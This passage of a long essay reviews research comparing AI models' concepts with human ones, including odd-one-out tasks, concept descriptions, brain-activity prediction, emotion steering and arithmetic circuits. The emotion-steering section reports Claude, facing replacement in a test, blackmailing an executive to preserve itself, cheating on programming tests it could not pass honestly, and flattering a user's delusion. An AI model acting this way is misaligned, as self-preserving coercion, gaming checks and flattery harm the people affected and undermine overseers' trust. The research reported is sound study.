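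In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put 4.7 million of these questions, covering 1,854 everyday objects, to each of two models. People had already answered them in the experiment behind Studdiford and colleagues' human map. GPT-3.5 received a short description of each object, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

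From each set of answers, the researchers built a map that gives every object a score on 66 dimensions. If $x_i$ is the list of scores for object $i$, the probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair, which leaves $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

where $x_i\cdot x_j$ means multiplying the two objects' scores on each dimension and adding up the results. A program adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the answers. The researchers then label each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

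Suppose the fire engine scores 1.5 as a vehicle and 1 for redness, the lorry 1.5 and 0, and the tomato 0 and 1. The products are 2.25 for the two vehicles, 1 for the two red things, and 0 for the lorry and the tomato. The tomato is then the odd one out 72% of the time and the lorry 21%. Without a dimension for redness, the lorry's share falls to 9%.

The maps for people, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all had dimensions for animals, food, transport and electronics. Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human one at more than 0.4. Only the human map had separate dimensions for red, white and black, even though Gemini had been given the photographs. The models also drew some finer distinctions than people, such as between livestock and wild animals. People took more dimensions into account at once. Explaining nearly all of what the full map could explain took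 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, but only 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5.

Du and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers and its internal activity lead to the same result, using two models whose activity they could read. In Qwen2-VL, which takes both images and text, similarities calculated from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those calculated from its activity correlated at only 0.42. The researchers read only the last layer of its visual system, so a more human-like arrangement could exist elsewhere in the network.

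Models newer than GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini still often disagree with people. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3-VL models on about 450,000 of the human choices. Guessing would get 33% right, and a perfect predictor would get about 69% because people disagree with one another. The models got 37% to 41% when they answered immediately, and the largest did worst. When they reasoned in writing first, they got 52% to 55%. Further training on human choices, with a written reason for each, brought all three to about 57%.

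Studdiford and colleagues compared their 77 models to find which design choices go with a more human-like map. Post-training on instructions mattered most, followed by the width of the layers and how much text a model can take in at once. Larger models and those trained on more data also scored higher on average, but neither factor made a separate difference once the researchers controlled for the others. Training on images did not help.

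The advantage of instruction training may partly reflect how the test works. A model that follows instructions better will give more sensible answers, so the map will look more human even if the concepts behind it haven't changed. Consistent with this, the models' scores correlated at 0.68 with their scores on a separate test of following instructions.

A system can also score highly without having much of a mind. FastText, a much smaller and simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, matched the human map notably well. GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that are far weaker on general tests. Simple statistics about words apparently contain much of what people know about how objects resemble each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) studied models as they inferred concepts from context and found that their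 representations predicted human judgements. It similarly concluded that a system can learn critical aspects of human concepts from language prediction alone.

### Describing a concept freely

An odd-one-out question offers only three possible answers, whereas someone describing a concept in their own words must decide what to mention. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two experiments of the second kind on 21 language models, including several leading models from early 2026.

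In their first experiment, the researchers gave each model 293 abstract nouns, such as "stability", and asked it to list four things that came to mind for each. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun", one for each kind of answer the researchers counted. A hug is something people can sense or do, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only a word association.

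People mentioned inner states far more often than the models did:

| | Inner states | Word associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

For each of the four kinds of answer, the researchers correlated its share of people's answers for each noun with its share of the model's, then averaged the four correlations. This can reveal differences that don't show in the totals. Suppose people describe grief mostly through feelings and trade mostly through objects, while a model does the opposite. The totals would be identical, but the correlation would be −1.

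The best of the 21 models was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, with a correlation of 0.375. The much smaller Qwen3 8B reached 0.373. Greater size, greater ability and training on images did not reliably raise the correlation. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, even though different companies had made them. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may be part of the reason.

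The ceiling of 0.97 is an estimate of how well the averages of two separate groups of people would agree. A single person would match a group average less closely, so even a model as human-like as a typical person would fall short of 0.97. But pooling the answers of all 21 models raised the correlation only to 0.39.

They tested several other explanations. Asking for 8 or 12 answers, in case the feelings came later in the list, raised the best result among the three models in the table to 0.35. Asking these models to recall personal experiences made the match worse. Asking them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude's correlation from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed GPT-5.4's. An AI model sorted the answers into the four kinds, but using human sorters instead would have changed the correlations by only about 0.01.

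Post-training accounts for some of the gap. Under the same conditions, the base version of Qwen3 8B reached 0.45 and the post-trained version 0.36. A small Gemma model showed the same pattern, but less strongly. Both base models still produced far too many word associations. They also needed worked examples to do the task at all, and those examples may have influenced their answers.

Translation could be another cause, because the original study used German words and the models read English ones. The second experiment makes translation unlikely to be the main cause. It used a different list of words, gave instructions in English, and asked for five clues that would help somebody guess each word. On 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.92.

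On 119 concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, still well short of 0.92, so Chlapanis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. However, the models resembled people about as much as they resembled one another on concrete words, but not on abstract ones.

### Rating a concept

The same 21 models did much better when the question specified what to consider. In a rating task, they scored their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 14 statements about each of 751 nouns. The statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion", covered subjects including colour, morality and time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

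The difference remains on the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, so the choice of words doesn't explain it. On these nouns, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when describing. The models evidently encode a good deal of information about which concepts involve feelings, but don't use it as people do when describing those concepts.

Movement of the body was a persistent weakness for the models in *The Grounding Gap*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings for it correlated with people's at only 0.12, and larger models in the same family were not consistently better. The leading models did well on the senses, with correlations above 0.8. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found models weak on both the senses and movement, in ratings of about 4,442 concepts.

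Chlapanis and colleagues then looked for this knowledge inside two small Gemma 3 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. To find candidate patterns, they wrote riddle-like sentences that ended just before a missing noun and recorded which patterns were active at that point. They then gave the models the 751 nouns and checked whether any of these patterns was more active for words that people had rated higher.

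For most of the 14 subjects, the best pattern correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, and some patterns correlated with them more strongly than the model's own answers did. Picking the best of many patterns inflates these correlations, but not by enough to explain them. With 751 words, the best of 10,000 unrelated patterns would typically reach only about 0.15.

Strengthening the patterns also changed the answers. Strengthening the one for inner states raised the share of answers about inner states by 9.4 percentage points, and strengthening the social one raised the share of social answers by 14.7 points. But the patterns matched the human categories only imperfectly. One of the best matches for the senses responded mainly to edible things, and one of the best for social life responded to family relationships. The researchers treat these results as exploratory because both models come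 from the same model family.

### Sorting things into categories

People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but most think a robin is the better example. A network could therefore sort items into the same categories as people without matching their judgments of which items are the best examples. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 models on both, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s.

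To test whether the networks' category boundaries matched people's, researchers had a program group the items by how close together each network placed them, then compared the groups with the human categories. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means identical groups. The models averaged about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

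Within categories, the networks matched people much less well. The researchers measured how close each network placed an item to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best matched these ratings less well than the input layer did. However, closeness to the category's name is a fairly crude measure, and a network might encode typicality in some other way.

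Shani and colleagues also argue that networks and people balance two aims differently. Broad categories are economical, because they leave less to remember, but they lump together things that differ. For $n$ items, the researchers combine the two costs as

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c\right) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar{e}_c\rVert^2$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in category $c$, $e_i$ is the position of item $i$ on the network's map, and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average position in its category. The part in brackets is the amount of detail, in bits, that the categories preserve about which item is which. The rest measures how spread out each category is. Lower totals are better, and the networks' own groups always had lower totals than the human categories. The researchers conclude that networks compress aggressively, while people keep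 "inefficient" concepts because these preserve nuance and support flexible reasoning.

This comparison favours the networks from the start. Suppose a network's map is a line with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 9 and the seal at 10. Grouping the animals into flyers and swimmers gives a spread of 0.25, while grouping them into birds and mammals gives 20.25. Each grouping also preserves one bit of detail, which brings the totals to 1.25 and 21.25. The biological grouping looks inefficient only because this map doesn't reflect biology. The program that forms the networks' groups is designed to keep the spread on the map small, so on almost any map its groups would beat categories that people drew up for other purposes. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and networks have different strategies, although the findings about boundaries and typical members don't have this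 problem.

### Predicting brain activity

All these tasks depend on what people say or choose. Brain recordings offer a comparison that doesn't, usually through functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as a person listens to a story or reads. Researchers give the same text to a language model and record its activity. They then look for weights that turn the model's activity into a prediction of the brain's:

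$$\hat{y}_v(t) = \sum_j w_{vj}\,h_j(t)$$

Here $h_j(t)$ is the activity of the model's neuron $j$ at time $t$, and $\hat{y}_v(t)$ is the predicted signal at point $v$ in the brain. Blood flow responds several seconds late, so researchers usually include the model's earlier activity too. They fit the weights on part of the recording and test the predictions on the rest. The brain score is the correlation between the predicted and actual signals.

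López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 functional MRI studies, 22 of which used this method. Larger and more capable models tended to have higher brain scores, as did models trained on images or sound as well as text. The reviewers see this as support for the Platonic hypothesis, since brains and networks would grow more alike if both were approaching the same picture of reality. Middle layers usually scored higher than final ones, perhaps because final layers specialise in choosing the next word.

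The evidence on size is mixed, though. As with CKA, wider layers can raise the score regardless of what the model has learned. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when they compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, was already close to the highest score. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights do as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. If so, a model can become far more capable without fitting the brain any better.

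A good brain score also doesn't require shared concepts. Suppose activity in part of the brain rises steadily through each sentence. A network that encodes its position in the sentence would predict this well, even if it represented nothing about what the words mean. The weights pick out whatever network activity helps the prediction and discount the rest, so a good score shows that the network contains some information about the brain's response, not that it is organised like a brain.

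*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi and Hadidi, 2024) shows that this worry applies in practice. Brain activity changes slowly, so each moment resembles the ones just before and after it. Some earlier studies had divided moments at random between fitting and testing, so a test moment often had close neighbours in the fitting data. With this method, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than language models did. When the researchers kept whole stretches of the recording separate, sentence length, position in the sentence and a fixed list of numbers for each word explained most of a trained model's score, and context added only a little.

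More recent work supports this caution. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) reports that targets whose correspondence with the brain had been destroyed still produced 83% to 92% of an alignment score. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither the difficulty of predicting the next word nor the compression of information explained which layers predicted it best. The paper concludes that the match is robust but is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than many had assumed.

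Still, the method alone doesn't explain the match. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared networks with similar designs and the same type of training task but different data. Those trained on protein sequences had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest one trained on text scored 0.23. Learning from language therefore makes a network's activity more useful for predicting the brain's response to language, even if much of the benefit comes from knowledge of individual words.

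*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) proposes stricter tests. A model should improve on simple baselines, reproduce the pattern of similarities between people's brains, and match a person's brain almost as well as another person's brain does.

### Why the answer depends on the task

Models match people less closely on tasks that leave more for the model to decide. A rating question names both the concept and the feature to consider, an odd-one-out question gives the objects but not the feature, and a free description leaves almost everything open. The best models cover about 87% of the distance from chance to the human ceiling when rating, about 62% when picking the odd one out after some reasoning, and about 39% when describing abstract nouns. These figures come from different models and measures, so their order is meaningful but the sizes of the gaps between them are not very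 informative.

Post-trained networks make more human-like choices between objects than base models do, but their descriptions are less human-like. This may be because post-training teaches a network to play a helpful assistant, who answers set questions well but explains "stability" more like a reference book than like someone remembering a wobbly ladder. If so, part of the gap between networks' and people's descriptions comes from the assistant character rather than the network itself. The base models' results are consistent with this, but they also show that the character can't explain the whole gap.

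Cannell can fairly claim that networks learn many human concepts from human output. Without a body or a childhood, they recover most familiar categories and identify which ideas people connect with feelings. But this doesn't show that they organise or use those concepts as people do. Older systems based on word statistics also do well on objects and categories, and few people, if any, think those systems have human-like minds.

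Yudkowsky and Soares can point to the descriptions, in which models resemble one another more than they resemble people. A model might also understand a concept but leave it out of its descriptions, just as an actress who understands drunkenness might not mention it when describing her own evening. However, the ratings are evidence against the idea that the models' concepts are simply alien, and the patterns in the Gemma models suggest that some of the same knowledge is present inside the network, not just in its answers.

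Wentworth's hypothesis, that the world itself leads different minds to the same concepts, fits the evidence better for physical things than for abstract ones. If it held equally for both, networks should agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. In the description experiments, this was roughly true for concrete words but not abstract ones. Developers who want an AI to be fair or honest depend on abstract concepts.

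## Whether networks use their concepts as people do

A network could represent fear as similar to anxiety, as people do, and still not use either concept when it generates text. When people feel fear, it changes what they pay attention to and what they do. A hiker who sees a bear forgets about lunch and starts looking for a way out. To find out whether a network's concepts have effects like this, researchers have to alter them and see how the output changes.

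### Finding a concept and altering it

One common method compares a network's activity on text that involves a concept with its activity on text in general. Suppose a layer has three neurons, whose average activity is (2, 5, 1) for stories about frightened people and (2, 1, 1) for all stories. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 4, 0), which is the pattern for fear. In a real layer, the pattern has thousands of numbers.

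A pattern found this way may have no effect on anything. A wall thermometer's reading rises when the heating is on, but warming the thermometer with your hand doesn't affect the boiler, whereas warming a thermostat switches the boiler off. Steering tests whether a pattern has an effect by adding it to the network's activity. If adding the fear pattern makes a network write more cautiously, some later part of the network must respond to it. But adding the pattern very strongly can produce activity that never occurs naturally, so a large effect from a small addition is better evidence.

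### Emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on topics such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. The instructions forbade naming the emotion, so the stories had to convey it through what people did and said. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its pattern is

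$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k}\bar{h}_k$$

They also removed the main ways in which activity varied during emotionally neutral conversations, since these had nothing to do with emotion.

The patterns respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the dose changed. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" one weaker. In another test, the user felt great and wanted more pills, but the "terrified" pattern was still stronger at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000, so it didn't just reflect the user's mood.

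Similar emotions have similar patterns. Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are, and the patterns vary mainly along two directions that roughly match these. For 45 emotions that people rated in an earlier study, the correlations with those ratings were 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. This did not surprise Anthropic, because simple word statistics might produce much the same arrangement, so the effects of steering are more informative.

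### Which choices changed

The researchers first asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, 64 in all, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as chess federations do for players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. On the usual Elo scale, the probability of choosing activity $A$ over activity $B$ is

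$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. The "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303 points, which would turn an even choice into 15%. These were strong pushes, half the typical size of the layer's activity.

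Much smaller pushes changed more serious decisions. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers recorded how often it resorted to blackmail when they added or subtracted a pattern at 5% of the typical size:

| Steering | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
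| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

They used an early version of the model, because the released one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

Another experiment used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating was about 5% when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" pattern and about 70% when they added it. Reducing "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" sometimes led to cheating with reasoning that read as composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation in the transcript.

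Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger made the assistant tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Both happiness and sadness made blackmail less likely. Reducing nervousness made it more likely and left few moral reservations in the assistant's reasoning.

A novelist might well have written these characters the same way. The results suggest that the network uses something like the shortcut described earlier for anger, in which many provocations raise one quantity, which makes many reactions more likely. However, the patterns' names come from human stories and may not fit everything the patterns do. The "desperate" pattern also became active when Claude noticed during a long programming session that it had used much of its token budget, so the pattern may represent running short of options as much as what a person would call despair. Anthropic also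 expects other mechanisms, some of them not human-like, to contribute to blackmail and cheating.

### Moods, acting and feeling

A person who gets bad news is usually still sad while reading a funny email. Anthropic found no such lasting state in Claude. Claude's internal patterns for emotions mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a grieving widow, they represent the widow's emotions, and they may return to representing the assistant's when the story ends. Claude has one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other person in the conversation, and it uses both sets for users, assistants and fictional characters.

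The researchers also searched directly for a lasting state by training a classifier to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It was right 39% to 83% of the time on new dialogues of the same types, compared with 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. A lasting mood could still exist in another form. Claude can consult its earlier activity as needed, so it could seem worried throughout a conversation without any one pattern staying active.

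These findings are partly consistent with the actress argument. An actress who predicts what the drinkers in a bar will do has to track each one's mood, and a network that uses the same patterns for every character seems to do something similar. But her knowledge of the drinkers does not affect how she drives home, whereas the "desperate" pattern affected whether Claude sent a threat.

The study leaves open whether Claude feels anything. Looking inside the network only partly avoids the problem that developers trained it to sound like us. A network that predicts frightened people well probably needs some representation of fear whether or not it feels any, so finding one is little evidence that it does. A pattern with emotional effects would be better evidence if the network had no reason to learn it for prediction. Human emotions also involve bodily changes, such as the release of hormones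 and a racing heart. Some theorists think that emotions result from bodily states, in which case Claude would have none. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

### How networks add

The network's emotion concepts have some of the effects that ours do. Networks give the same answers to addition problems as people do, but reach them by less familiar steps.

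Lindsey and colleagues traced two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku follows in parallel when it adds 36 and 59. In one, which is approximate, patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a pattern for sums near 92. In the other, patterns for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 activate a pattern for sums ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so 95 is the only one within 5 of 92, and any estimate less than 5 away from 95 would give the same answer.

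Like the model, many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. But the model explained its answer by saying it carried the 1, and nothing in the traced steps corresponds to that. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do them through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors. People misdescribe their own thinking too. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 may explain it as seven eights added together.

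The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in three other models suggests how a network can add without carrying. They describe the encoding of a number $a$ with a line and several circles:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The line shows the number's approximate size, and each circle shows its remainder after division by $T$. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase where each full turn leaves you facing the same way, one floor up. Adding on the circle for 10 works like the clock-face sums described earlier, with ten hours instead of twelve, so 6 + 9 ends at 5.

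To check that a model used the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J, an older open model, a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced its activity for that number with the helix's approximation of its activity for the right one. This raised the score for the right answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they used the full activity for the right number. For multiplying by 1.5, the gains were 5.2 and 7.9, so the models probably encode something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

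The same adding mechanism can serve other purposes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could have gone halfway round. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the sum 6 + 8 into a different question about months, the model often answered February. Copying activity from the August question into a sum often produced 14. The model used the same 28 neurons in one layer to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

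Some people work out months this way, while others count on their fingers. Llama's main steps could therefore be a person's, but nobody consciously adds 8 and 6 by turning circles. Researchers haven't traced a sum through a person's neurons in this detail, so we can compare the network only with the methods people describe.

Llama also makes human-looking errors for less human reasons. It got 82% of questions about gaps of up to a year right, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December, where a person might lose count. But on longer gaps, such as twenty months after October, Llama had often worked out the sum (10 + 20 = 30) and then failed to turn it into a month.

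Goodfire, the AI company whose researchers took part in the study, cautions in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the account is incomplete, because the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to steer the answers. The tests that copied activity from one question to another don't have this weakness.

### The same picture from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can produce exactly the right output from a disordered internal structure. Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image came from a small network that computes a point's colour from its position. The researchers trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights,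 to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

The networks are very different inside. The bred network uses mostly the same connections for both halves of the face, and has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network builds the two halves separately, and its patterns become symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing any of its weights distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this structure "fractured", because it splits one idea into unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

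They compare the bred network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that imitates the brain's outputs, though they call the analogy imperfect. If the analogy holds, the distillation Cannell describes could copy a mind's answers without its organisation.

The difference may come from the order of learning. The bred network's ancestors produced symmetrical images long before any of them produced a skull, and later images inherited the symmetry. Children likewise learn arithmetic before calculus. A language model is trained on both at once, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has learned to add properly.

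Kumar and colleagues report that in all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They suggest that it may have unified its ways of adding, or may just handle more cases while remaining as internally disordered as GPT-3.

The skull example is weak evidence about large models, because a network that has to draw only one picture gains little from representing the picture's symmetry. Doing so would help much more if the network had to draw a million faces. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured concept, but they expect the problem to persist where data is scarce, particularly at the frontiers of knowledge.

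Evidence from arithmetic is mixed. Llama's adding mechanism is shared between tasks rather than fractured. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that Claude's pattern for adding 6 and 9 became active in a citation of volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded around 1960. Predicting the volume's year, 1995, meant adding 36 to 59, and those numbers end in 6 and 9. When the researchers substituted the pattern for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Yet Feucht and colleagues found that Llama could not do explicit arithmetic with remainders after division by 12, although it does something equivalent when it turns 14 into February. It seems to share the addition between tasks but not the final step of taking the remainder.

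### Mistakes on easy questions

Mistakes can reveal a method that correct answers hide, as Tom's forgotten carries did. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and has to say how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

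The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the probability that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers out of six to variant $j$, then

$$\text{score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

where $\binom{c}{4}$ is the number of ways to choose four answers from $c$. A model that makes a single mistake in its 24 answers is 96% accurate, but its score for that family is only 1/3, because four answers picked at random from the six will include the wrong one two times in three.

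The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every question, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Some weaker models had strict scores as low as 19%.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Individuals working without a calculator got 91% right on a single try, a lower score than the best models got, though they saw only one question from each family. Kelly and colleagues did not give anyone the same question several times, so we don't know how consistent people are. The exam also includes only questions that some model had failed and that at least three of four people had solved. It is therefore better evidence of where models fail than of how often they fail on easy questions in general.

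Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models. Its designers tried to exclude questions that a model could answer from general knowledge without the picture. Engineers can fool image networks by changing pixels so slightly that people see no difference, but models got the mugs and the neon sign wrong without any such changes.

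A short-sighted person may miscount mugs and still know exactly what a mug is, so poor eyesight does not imply strange concepts. It is more unusual to combine such failures with mathematical skill. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures with recent successes in mathematics, including AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kumar and colleagues had expected disorder to do most harm at the frontiers of knowledge, yet models have done remarkably well there while miscounting mugs. A blind mathematician might also prove theorems and be unable to count the mugs, but would normally say so instead of giving a wrong number.

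Other errors resemble human biases. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace every other word in a sentence beginning "I am", starting with "I". It changed "I" to "you" or "we", but it also changed "am", which it was supposed to leave alone, to "are". They take this as a sign that grammar and instruction following are entangled in the model. But many people would make the same mistake, because the habit of correct grammar is hard to suppress.

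Affection can also distort judgement. In Anthropic's study, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally pushed back politely, but with a stronger "loving" pattern it suggested the user might be painting with "extraordinary intuition". People sometimes indulge those they love in the same way.

These resemblances are limited evidence of human-like thinking, because the network could have learned people's grammatical habits and evasions meant kindly from its training text. Errors that people rarely make, such as miscounting the mugs, are harder to explain as imitation and may reveal more about how the network itself works.

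## Whether reinforcement learning and greater ability lead away from human thought

Most of the networks described so far learned mainly by predicting human text. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, which might make a system less human-like even if imitating human text made it human-like at first.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a formula for answer-only training, in which a model earns reward for a correct final answer however it got there. If a model reads question $x$, writes some reasoning $z$ and then answers, its expected reward is

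$$R = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes that reasoning and $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$ is the probability that it then gives the correct answer $y^*$. A model that reasons in clear English and is right 95% of the time scores 0.95, and so does one that writes gibberish and is right 95% of the time. Under imitation, the gibberish would score very badly because human solutions don't look like that.

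Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only a model's answers allows its language to drift any distance from human language, whereas imitation limits the drift. They do not show how far it usually drifts. Developers also reward answers that people prefer, which favours ordinary language.

### Chess without human games

Chess is the clearest case, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned it without human examples. The program started with random weights and became much stronger than any person by playing against itself. For each position, its network gives every move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then explores the promising moves, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games.

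In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts inside the network. They took positions from human games and calculated values such as whether the king was in check and how mobile each side's pieces were. Then they looked for weights that would predict these values from the network's activity, much as researchers predict brain signals from language models. Many human concepts became predictable during training, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

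The researchers also worked out how much each piece was worth to AlphaZero, by fitting its estimate of who would win with

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\Big(b + \sum_i w_i d_i\Big)$$

where $d_i$ is one side's advantage in pieces of type $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that piece, $b$ is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives the piece's value in pawns. After about 128,000 training steps, the values were close to the ones that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

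This is good evidence for Wentworth's idea that different minds find the same concepts, since AlphaZero couldn't have copied these from people. However, the rules of chess make some of them hard to miss, because a player who doesn't value the queen will lose. The method also finds only concepts that researchers already have a formula for, and doesn't show that the network uses them.

AlphaZero also showed signs of diverging from human thought. As it improved, a conventional chess program's measure of threats became easier to predict from the network's activity, then harder. Most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. AlphaZero also learned openings in a different order from people. People nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares in early recorded games, then gradually took up other first moves. AlphaZero began by trying all 20 legal first moves equally,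 then narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records come mostly from experts, whereas AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. In one famous opening, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of at least 88%, and two others gave the other reply at least 85%. A preference that differs from ours is weak evidence of an alien mind, because the same program can acquire different preferences by chance.

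### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people don't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. A concept was a pattern $v$ that was at least as strong throughout the chosen line:

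$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every step } t$$

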